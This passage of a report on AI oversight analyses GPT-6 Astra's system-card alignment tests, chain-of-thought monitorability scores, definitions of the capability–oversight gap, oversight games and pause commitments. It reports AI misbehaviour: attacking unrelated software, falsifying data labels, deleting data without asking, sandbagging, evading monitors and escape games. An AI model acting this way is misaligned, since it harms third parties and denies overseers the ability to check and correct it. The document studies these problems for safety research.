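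A second comparison used tasks closer to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the next turn, while another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that Astra's behaviour improved on ordinary coding work, although the models may have recognised some of the remaining tasks as tests without showing it.

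The outside tests covered rarer situations. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. If those 20,000 runs were a random sample of real use under the same instructions, we could be 95% confident that the true rate of falsification was below about 1 in 6,700.

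In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

AISI found clearly bad behaviour when it gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects that had nothing to do with its task. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI could not tell how far this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that its targets are fake, the results are much less alarming. But in earlier security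 incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking harmful actions, so a model's sincere belief that nobody will get hurt is not much protection. In its other main test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

According to Astra's system card, Apollo, one of two outside groups that tested the model's alignment, said that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Apollo did not judge the safety of the whole product, which also depends on monitoring and on restrictions on dangerous requests. AISI reported specific findings and the limits of its tests. These statements support a narrower claim than the one in an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about slowing AI down, which said that "the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe" and that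 OpenAI released it anyway. The episode's figure of "around half the time" for test awareness is accurate for Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning effort, but the rate was below one in ten in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks.

Even the narrower claim matters for a pause rule. Apollo's tests did not show that Astra was dangerous, so a rule that stops training only on evidence of danger would have let OpenAI continue. The tests also provided no positive evidence of alignment, so they would not have helped OpenAI meet a rule that requires it. OpenAI had its own results, but it acknowledged in a revision of the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

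### Reading the chain of thought

If tests cannot establish how a model will behave, developers have to rely more on monitoring, which is much easier when they can read the model's chain of thought. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argued for protecting this readability in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose subtitle calls it a "new and fragile opportunity".

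Monitoring of this kind does not require a complete record of how a model reached its answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) explains that a model may leave harmless reasoning unwritten. A safety case needs dangerous tasks to be hard enough that the model has to reason about them in writing that a monitor can understand. The safety case fails if the model can do such a task without writing out its reasoning, or if it can write in a hidden code.

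*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the tests the company uses to score monitorability. One model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. In some tests, researchers add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether it affected the first model's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify the steps the first model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The researchers already know what the monitor should answer, so they can count its mistakes.

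The score combines two rates. The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases that it clears. OpenAI calls the combination g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of the two:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the cheating but clears no honest work, so it scores 0. One that flags half of all work at random scores 0.25. The score depends on both the monitor and the model, so a stronger monitor could raise it even if the model had not changed.

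Across OpenAI's tests, monitors generally do better when the model writes more, and monitors that can read the reasoning do much better than those that see only actions. Length helps explain why Astra scored lower than Sol, because Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought and more often writes almost nothing, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. Astra also scored lower at most lengths when the two models' reasoning was equally long, though the difference narrowed as the reasoning got longer. In a few tests the difference remained in long chains of thought. In some of these cases, a hint had changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

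Monitors that saw only Astra's actions scored higher than they had with Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint. In one test, however, the score rose only because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring depends on. One condition is that reading a model's reasoning adds something to watching its actions, so a shrinking difference between the scores with and without the reasoning is a warning sign. The difference was smaller for Astra than for Sol, because the score with the reasoning fell and the score without it rose.

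These scores show how well monitoring works now. Two other measurements give an earlier warning because they track abilities that a model could use to escape monitoring, whether or not it has ever tried. The first is how much a model can do without written reasoning, which AISI expressed as a time horizon for math competition problems. The second is controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase. A low controllability score is reassuring because a model that can't follow a simple rule about its reasoning would probably struggle to disguise it.

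| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the chain of thought followed (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, in chains of thought of 750–1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Simulated coding tasks with visible test awareness (OpenAI) | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |

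Astra did better than Sol only in the last row, which concerns behaviour. All the other rows, which concern people's ability to check that behaviour, got worse in a single model generation. AISI cautions that its 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitors, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

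AISI's human readers could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests scoring how well a person could follow the reasoning. An AI monitor might understand more than a person, so the human score gives an early warning and a lower bound on how much the monitor could understand. Outside testers may depend on summaries of the reasoning rather than the original text. On some long hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries that AISI should have received were missing.

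OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter account published alongside the system card, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and that developers need ways of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI has not established why monitorability fell. It is fairly confident that directly grading the chain of thought in training was not the cause, and quite confident that the model's architecture was not either. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts the second claim, because Astra uses a new technique called recurrent depth. Such techniques generally run the same layers of a network several times, which lets a model compute more before it writes anything. If a training method caused the decline, OpenAI could change it in its next model, but if models need written reasoning less as they get better, the decline will continue under any method.

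Any required score for monitoring has to take account of how many tasks the model performs and how much harm the worst of them could do. Suppose models carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in 0.06% of them, close to the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra in the coding simulation. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 99% of innocent tasks has an excellent score of 0.89, but it would still miss 60 serious cases a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms alongside 540 correct ones. That may be tolerable if the typical case is a deleted file, but it is far too weak if a single missed case could mean a stolen model.

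OpenAI has promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. The system card gives no figure for that limit. In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed monitorability as the company's preferred basis for deciding when developers may pass a first shared capability threshold.

### What developers conclude about control

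A model's honest mistakes are easier for a monitor to catch than deliberate concealment, so OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. It concluded that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks and was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did far better, and the most sensitive of them caught nearly every attempt in the main sabotage test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a monitor would probably notice if it attempted a harmful task that required extended thought.

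Sandbagging is harder to catch because a deliberate failure can look the same as a genuine one. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to detect covert sandbagging reliably. Its results don't suggest that Astra sandbags without being instructed to. But low capability scores were already uncertain, and interpreting them now also depends partly on trust in the model's alignment.

There was some evidence that telling Astra about a monitor changes its behaviour. In one test, OpenAI told it to attack a server, and Astra wrote much less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Monitors that also saw its actions still caught every successful attack. In a sandbagging test, similar information made little difference. OpenAI also asked Astra to make itself look more or less monitorable, and it could lower its monitorability score but not raise it. That is mildly reassuring, since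 a model would need to raise its score to gain undeserved trust.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, relies on a different argument. It argues that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and could not have undermined the tests that led to this conclusion. One reason given for the second claim is that the model was too unreliable at complex tasks. That was a reasonable argument for Opus 4.6, but it gets weaker as models become more capable, so each new generation needs other, better evidence.

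### Safety scores that only measure capability

Astra's results are informative because behaviour and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Many published safety benchmarks could not have shown this, because their scores rise almost automatically as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced its title as a term for presenting such gains as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, get higher safety scores and announce that safety was keeping pace with capability, without having done any safety work.

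Ren and colleagues gave each model a capability score based on 12 standard benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. To calculate it, they used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models they studied, that scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in results. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the orders are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to be less safe. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

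| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
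| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table overlap with general capability at least as much as ordinary capability tests do. A benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether it has this problem. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, and more capable models know more. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what a model does, and more capable models did worse on them. Even two measures of the same property can differ in this respect. The Brier score, another common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy.

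A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model that gives fewer wrong medical answers is safer for patients. But it can't show whether oversight has fallen behind capability, because its score would rise either way. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything useful. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, Ren's team recommends that anyone who proposes a safety test report its correlation with capability.

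The study's models are now old and weak by frontier standards. More recent results give examples of oversight getting harder as models improve, but they compare far fewer models. Li and colleagues found that evaluation awareness was highest in the newest model they compared from each company. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than its predecessors that it is being tested. Astra was more capable than Sol and harder to monitor. A rule based on the gap needs measurements like these, which can count against a developer even while its models are improving.

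## Defining and measuring the gap between the two

METR measures capability in hours of human work, OpenAI measures it in perplexity, and auditors measure oversight by the share of planted flaws they find. Subtracting a detection rate of 58% from a time horizon of 16 hours is meaningless, so measuring the gap between capability and oversight requires putting both on one scale. One way to do that is to ask how capable a model could be before its developer could no longer show that its risk was acceptable.

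### Four definitions and an invented example

Let C be the capability of the best model in existence, on whatever scale seems most useful. Let S be the highest capability on that scale at which a developer can show, with today's interpretability, evaluation, monitoring and control, that the risk is acceptable. S depends partly on what people will accept, so two researchers who agree about every test result may still put it in different places. If C grows by c points a year and S by s, "the gap" can mean any of four things:

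- the level gap, C − S, which is how far the frontier has moved beyond what developers can show to be safe;
- the time gap, the T for which S(t + T) = C(t), which is how long S will take to reach today's C, or (C − S) / s if S grows steadily;
- the rate gap, c − s, which is how fast the level gap is widening;
- the risk gap, R − R*, where R is the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) and R* is the most that people will tolerate.

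In an invented example, C is 160 and grows by 15 points a year, while S is 150 and grows by 10. The level gap is 10 points, the time gap is one year and the rate gap is 5 points a year. If these rates hold, in a year C will be 175 and S will be 160, so the level gap will be 15 points and the time gap a year and a half. If developers instead stop raising capability and safety work keeps its speed, S reaches 160 after a year and the gap closes. If safety work slows to half its speed during the pause, closing the gap takes two years.

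Slowing capability growth from 15 points a year to 10 would hold the level gap at 10 points, and slowing it to 5 would close the gap in two years. If capability and oversight return to their old growth rates after a one-year pause, the gap will be back to 10 points within two years.

Measuring the risk gap requires one more assumption, about how steeply risk rises beyond S. Suppose people tolerate a 1% yearly chance of some disaster, so the risk at S is 1%. If the risk doubles with every 5 points of capability, it is 4% at C, or 3 percentage points too high. If it doubles with every 20 points, it is about 1.4%, or less than half a point too high. The level gap is 10 points in both cases, but the case for an expensive pause is much stronger when the risk is 4%.

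The level and rate gaps also depend on the choice of scale, which is a problem for an index with arbitrary units, such as Epoch's. Suppose we redraw the invented scale so that the interval from 150 to 160 counts for 20 points and the rest is unchanged. S now grows by 20 points in the coming year and C still grows by 15, so the rate gap changes sign even though only the scale has changed. The time gap is still one year, because S takes just as long to reach C's current level.

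That makes the time gap the most robust of the four, but it requires a forecast of safety research, and it has no finite value if that research stalls. People also confuse it with the time since C passed today's S. In the example, that happened eight months ago, because C is 10 points above S and grows by 15 points a year. A pause would need to last the year that safety takes to catch up, not the eight months it is behind.

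### Three hard cases

If a very capable model has harmless aims but nobody can verify this, the level gap is large, because S depends on what a developer can show. The risk gap depends on who is estimating the risk. Someone who could see the model's aims would worry much less, but the people deciding on a pause have only the evidence, which may not rule out a disaster. Even a model with harmless aims could be dangerous, since one that does whatever its users ask can help a criminal. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* summarises a further concern from OpenAI's leaders, that even a system built to follow instructions could become hard to control once people cannot understand its decisions and actions.

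If the gap meant the unexplained part of a model, it could be large even for a weak model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features, or recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had identified at most about 3% of Sonnet's concepts. The gap would therefore have been at least 97%, although Sonnet was too weak to cause a catastrophe however little anyone understood it.

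S is correct in this case, since showing that a model cannot do serious harm is one way to show that its risk is acceptable. But that argument no longer applies once models can do serious harm, and after that S can rise only as fast as understanding, monitoring and control improve. A long record of S keeping up with weak models is therefore poor evidence that it will keep up with strong ones.

The hardest case is oversight that improves because models do. A new model may be a better monitor than the last one, or a better assistant to safety researchers, and then S and C are no longer independent. A simple way to write this is:

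s = a + b × c

Here a is the yearly growth in S if capability stood still, and b is how many points S gains with each new point of C. In the invented example, a could be 5 and b one third, so S grows by 5 + 15/3 = 10 points a year. A pause sets c to zero, so S grows by only 5 points a year and the gap takes two years to close. With these values, capability can grow by at most 7.5 points a year without widening the gap, down from 10.

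Slowing down narrows the gap if b is below 1, because each advance in capability then adds less to S than to C. If b is above 1, speeding up would close the gap sooner than pausing. People who want capable AI quickly so that it can solve the safety problem are in effect assuming that b is high. Pachocki's expectation that AI will speed up alignment research less than pretraining suggests that it is low. Nobody has measured b, and it may change as models improve.

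### Carlsmith's safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, an essay from March 2025. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Power here includes the access people give the AI as well as its abilities. The developer's "safety range" extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range, and Carlsmith names three "security factors" that help with this: safety progress, which extends the range; risk evaluation, which tracks and forecasts how dangerous a given step would be; and capability restraint, which holds the frontier back when necessary.

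He compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are coated in toxic slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a rather weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

The top of Carlsmith's range differs from S because his range covers what a developer can do safely, whether or not anyone can show it. A company whose training reliably produced harmless models, but which couldn't prove it, would be inside its safety range with poor risk evaluation, but would have a gap under the definition of S used here. Carlsmith's separation of safety from risk evaluation is better for deciding which research to fund, since such a company needs better risk evaluation, not safer training methods. S is better for a rule about pausing, because whoever applies the rule can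 act only on what the evidence shows.

Carlsmith calls his picture a toy model and lists what it leaves out. Capability has many dimensions, so a model could be inside the range for answering medical questions and outside it for hacking. Safety is a matter of degree, though the picture works for any fixed standard of safety. A developer that knows a safe way to build something may still choose an unsafe one. With several developers, each has its own frontier and its own range, and one company's caution doesn't protect people from another's mistakes. He also says that people can disagree about where the range ends, and that someone who considers AI safe by default might set no limit.

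In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith considers how models could improve their own oversight and describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up the development of still more capable AI. In the other, people use AI that is already safe to improve the three security factors, which then lets them use more capable AI safely. The second loop has to outpace or restrain the first. He expects disaster if the problem is fairly hard, capability research gets enormous amounts of AI labour, safety research cannot use such labour comparably well, and nobody exercises much restraint.

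Carlsmith sees a possible "sweet spot" between models too weak to help much and models able to disempower humanity. A pause there could achieve more than an earlier one, because researchers would have AI that can radically speed up their work. In the equation above, a is larger at that point, since safety work can move fast without any further growth in capability. But he doubts that developers can count on reaching the sweet spot or staying in it for long, and he accepts that people have reason to distrust anyone who promises to race to the edge of danger and then stop. Earlier restraint might also make later restraint easier by giving everyone practice.

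In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith warns against imagining a single pause during which people solve the problem, after which the race resumes as before. He prefers standards that apply again at each new level of capability, with a realistic way of meeting them. In the invented example, the gap came back within two years of the pause, which supports his view.

In the same essay, Carlsmith shows why the size of the risk gap doesn't determine how long to wait. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he assumes a further 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence would eliminate both, each year of delay means another year of those deaths and that risk. He calculates that delay is worth it as long as it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year,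 depending on whether one counts the deaths of individuals or the loss of civilisation. He thinks a reduction of that size would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. On this reasoning, even a very large risk doesn't justify waiting if waiting does nothing to reduce it.

### Games between weak overseers and strong models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, came closest to measuring capability and oversight on one scale. In their paper, "scalable oversight" means weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat it.

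They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Every model played every other model in both roles, as the Guard (the overseer) and as the Guard's opponent, and received a rating for each role. A Guard wins half its games against an opponent with an equal rating, and 1 in 11 against an opponent rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

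The hypothesis was that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once play is perfect. Tests with a simple counting game confirmed this. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models wrote useless programs for playing the game, better models improved steadily, and the best found the winning strategy and could not improve further.

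The four oversight games were more varied. In Mafia, villagers try to identify the one player secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds and a third model judges. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company called OpenMind tries to escape from a monitor while another model narrates what happens.

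| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Guard's success against a Houdini 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is barely better than a judge would do by tossing a coin. The success rates are calculated from the fitted lines and assume the best available strategy, which may be a chain of overseers. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier than overseeing the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

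Whether a chain helps depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose ability helps both roles equally and the total gap is 400 points. If neither side has that advantage, one jump succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 5.8% together, so the chain does worse than the single jump. If the Guard has a 400-point head start against an equally capable opponent, one jump succeeds 50% of the time and two steps together succeed 58% of the time. A developer would therefore benefit from building a large advantage into the oversight task before relying on such a chain.

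The most important result for the definitions above is that the same level gap of 400 points goes with success rates from 9% to 52%, depending on the game. A level gap therefore cannot be converted into a risk without knowing what the overseer has to do. More encouragingly, general ability helped the overseer more than the model trying to escape in three of the four games. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis produced working flaws more often but were not better at hiding them.

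These results come from games between models from around the beginning of 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to. The planted flaws were often obvious to humans, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. Engels and colleagues tested single steps of oversight, then calculated the results for chains by assuming that one step's failure doesn't affect the next. If a flaw in one overseer carried over into the model it approved, a real chain could do much worse. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how likely people are to keep control of GPT-6 Astra.

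The study also gives a formula for repeated risk. If each attempt to oversee a new system has a probability p of permanent failure and attempts come at intervals of τ, the time after which the chance of still being in control falls to one half is:

t½ = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

With a 10% risk each time and a new system every six months, that is about three years and four months. A risk tolerance that seems low for one model can be far too high for a company that expects to release a dozen.

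### Weak supervisors and strong students

A different line of research measures how well a weak supervisor can train a strong model. This work began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI. The eventual concern was people supervising superhuman AI, but, as *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) notes, researchers had no superhuman models or tasks to experiment on. Burns and colleagues therefore used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

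The procedure has three steps, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out. Researchers train the small model on correct answers and record its score. They train the large model, the student, on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could have reached. The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, is:

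PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (best possible score − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be (72 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.6. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) explains that a PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers, and the measure is invalid if the supervisor beats the ceiling.

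Burns and colleagues found that students generally outperformed their supervisors. On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered a decent share of the gap when supervisor and student were close, but larger students recovered less. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, which was the task most similar to training a commercial chatbot.

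Later work has made the measure look less dependable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested the effect of changed conditions using photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of them, the student did worse than its weak supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak supervisors gave no meaningful insight, and reported plain accuracy instead. A small gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling can cause this kind of problem, because PGR divides by that gap. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 62%, a one-point error in the student's score changes PGR by 0.5.

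PGR has a deeper problem as a measure of the capability-oversight gap, because researchers need correct answers to calculate the ceiling, and where people have correct answers they can supervise the model directly. PGR also measures how much ability a weak supervisor can bring out, not whether the supervisor can check the result. A supervisor that scored 1 would have trained a model much better than itself, but would still have to decide whether to trust it.

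### Pairing risk with control

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a common scale. The framework, from the organisation SaferAI, borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, then chooses key risk indicators (measurable signs of danger, such as a score on a hacking test) and key control indicators (measurable signs that safeguards work). Thresholds are paired, so if a risk indicator reaches a certain level, a control indicator must reach a certain level too. If the developer cannot meet the control threshold, it must pause development until it can.

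Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, the developer must maintain a specified level of security against theft so that the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1%.

Fixing any two of tolerance, risk threshold and control threshold determines the third. If a developer fixes its tolerance and knows how good its controls are, the highest risk reading it may allow is the same quantity as S. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most severe risks, so in practice a developer can mainly adjust capability.

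The link between the thresholds has to come from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how harm could happen, with a probability for each step. For instance, experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such quantitative links are hard to establish with current methods. A developer could satisfy every pair of thresholds and still exceed its risk tolerance if the experts' estimates were wrong.

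A developer can measure containment by security level and deployment controls by how often users get around a model's restrictions, but measures of control are weakest for models capable of serious harm. Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that such a model won't cause that harm, and they judged in early 2025 that no method yet gave strong assurance for large language models. One indicator they suggest is the percentage of a network's components that researchers can reverse-engineer accurately. It has the same drawback as the count of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, because nobody knows what percentage would be enough for a given model to be safe.

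*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives criteria for grading companies on whether each of their risk thresholds has matching thresholds for containment and deployment. It has separate criteria for thresholds stated in words and in numbers. Outsiders can more easily check whether a monitor caught 95% of test attacks than whether security is "strong".

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November has a similar structure. According to Business Standard, the company's leaders want to limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities, and to require safeguards before systems cross each successive threshold. The distance between AI and human capabilities is a fifth possible meaning of "the gap", but by itself it would be a poor basis for a pause. Human ability barely changes from year to year, so a fixed limit on that distance amounts to a cap on AI capability.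 The proposal relates to oversight through the safeguards it requires.

### A forecast of the time gap

Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability implies a gap that can be measured in years. He would "bet strongly" that within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, a true "MRI for AI". He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it came that early, and interpretability took as long as he expected, interpretability would arrive three to nine years after the AI it was needed for.

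He suggested that export controls on chips could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. Even the whole lead would be shorter than the shortest gap his dates imply, so his plan would work only if interpretability arrived sooner than he expected or powerful AI arrived later. Anthropic had set a more ambitious goal, for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

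By the end of 2026, the capability half of the forecast looked reasonable. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Business Standard reports that Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight kinds of task, improving its designs from automated feedback without human input between rounds. Some were at least ten times as efficient as published circuits. Although 2027 had not yet begun, Epoch's tests of AI on its own work suggest that models did not yet amount to a country of geniuses.

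Interpretability has made less visible progress towards its goal. In 2025, Amodei was encouraged by an exercise in which several teams found a planted flaw, some of them with interpretability tools. Later auditing exercises were less encouraging. Auditors misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging exercise, and interpretability tools only slightly helped the small model that did the auditing in *AuditBench*. Anthropic's researchers may have better methods than they have published, but nothing in these results suggests that interpretability will reliably detect most problems by 2027. Amodei's own forecast of 5 to 10 years cannot be proved wrong before 2030.

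How long a pause has to last depends heavily on which kind of oversight people decide to wait for. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is short compared with a time gap of three years or more, but Amodei wants the delay to bring a higher standard of security and alignment, which may take less time to reach than a working MRI for AI.

### What nobody has measured

None of these methods gives a value of S for a current frontier model. Engels and colleagues measured how often weak models beat stronger ones at games, Burns and colleagues measured how much ability weak labels bring out, and SaferAI's pairs depend on expert estimates. Each method works best where researchers already know the right answer, so it works less well for the undiscovered problems where S matters most.

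These experiments also leave out the human part of oversight, because the overseers are mostly other models. At a company, oversight depends on whether employees have time to read a monitor's alerts and whether managers will stop a profitable project when the alerts look bad. A company could improve its monitors and still lose oversight capacity by giving the same ten people ten times as many alerts.

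Even a good estimate might not reveal whether a gap exists. If the invented C of 160 were uncertain by 5 points either way and S by 10, the level gap could be anything from −5 to 25. Developers would then have to decide whether the rule should treat an uncertain gap as real, and more careful measurement cannot answer that question.

Planners of a pause would benefit most from knowing how fast S rises while capability stays constant. Researchers could begin to estimate this from old models. The *AuditBench* models, for example, stay the same, so auditors could audit them again every six months with their newest methods and record when they first find 95% of the flaws. To separate the effect of better AI from that of better human ideas, they could run each audit twice, once with the newest model as an assistant and once with the model they used at the start. The difference would roughly indicate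 how much a pause would slow safety progress.

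## Thresholds that make further training depend on safeguards

Nobody has measured how capable a model can be before oversight of it becomes inadequate, so companies and governments have settled for rules that require less knowledge. Such a rule, called an if-then commitment, specifies an ability, the safeguards that a model with that ability needs, and the work that must stop if those safeguards are missing.

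*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how METR, where Painter is policy director, worked out the approach with its advisers in early 2023. One of his examples is a model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests. It would also need to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because a thief could train the refusals away. A developer that hasn't met both requirements stops work on more capable models until it has.

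Painter thinks that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on such a rule, because it requires nothing unless the dangerous ability appears. It also gives managers a reason to hire safety and security staff early, since missing safeguards could delay their next model. The rule still has drawbacks for people who doubt the ability will appear, because somebody has to pay for the tests and a false alarm could stop useful work. One person told Painter that meeting the security requirements might take a company's entire staff of 30 away from research.

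Painter also foresaw trouble with testing for the ability. Early safety claims mostly relied on the model failing dangerous tasks, which meant it needed no further safeguards. But on METR's research tasks, which took experts eight hours, models already did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected developers to need other triggers, such as incident reports, and other safeguards, such as monitoring and control, and the proposals of 2026 moved in that direction.

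The early commitments were vague. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this by comparing them to a rough first version of a product, which a company tries out and improves. He advises critics to look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open. This approach is reasonable for a badly worded test, but harder to accept for the promise to stop, because a company that can rewrite its promise shortly before it applies has not restricted itself much.

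### Anthropic's pledge to pause and its withdrawal

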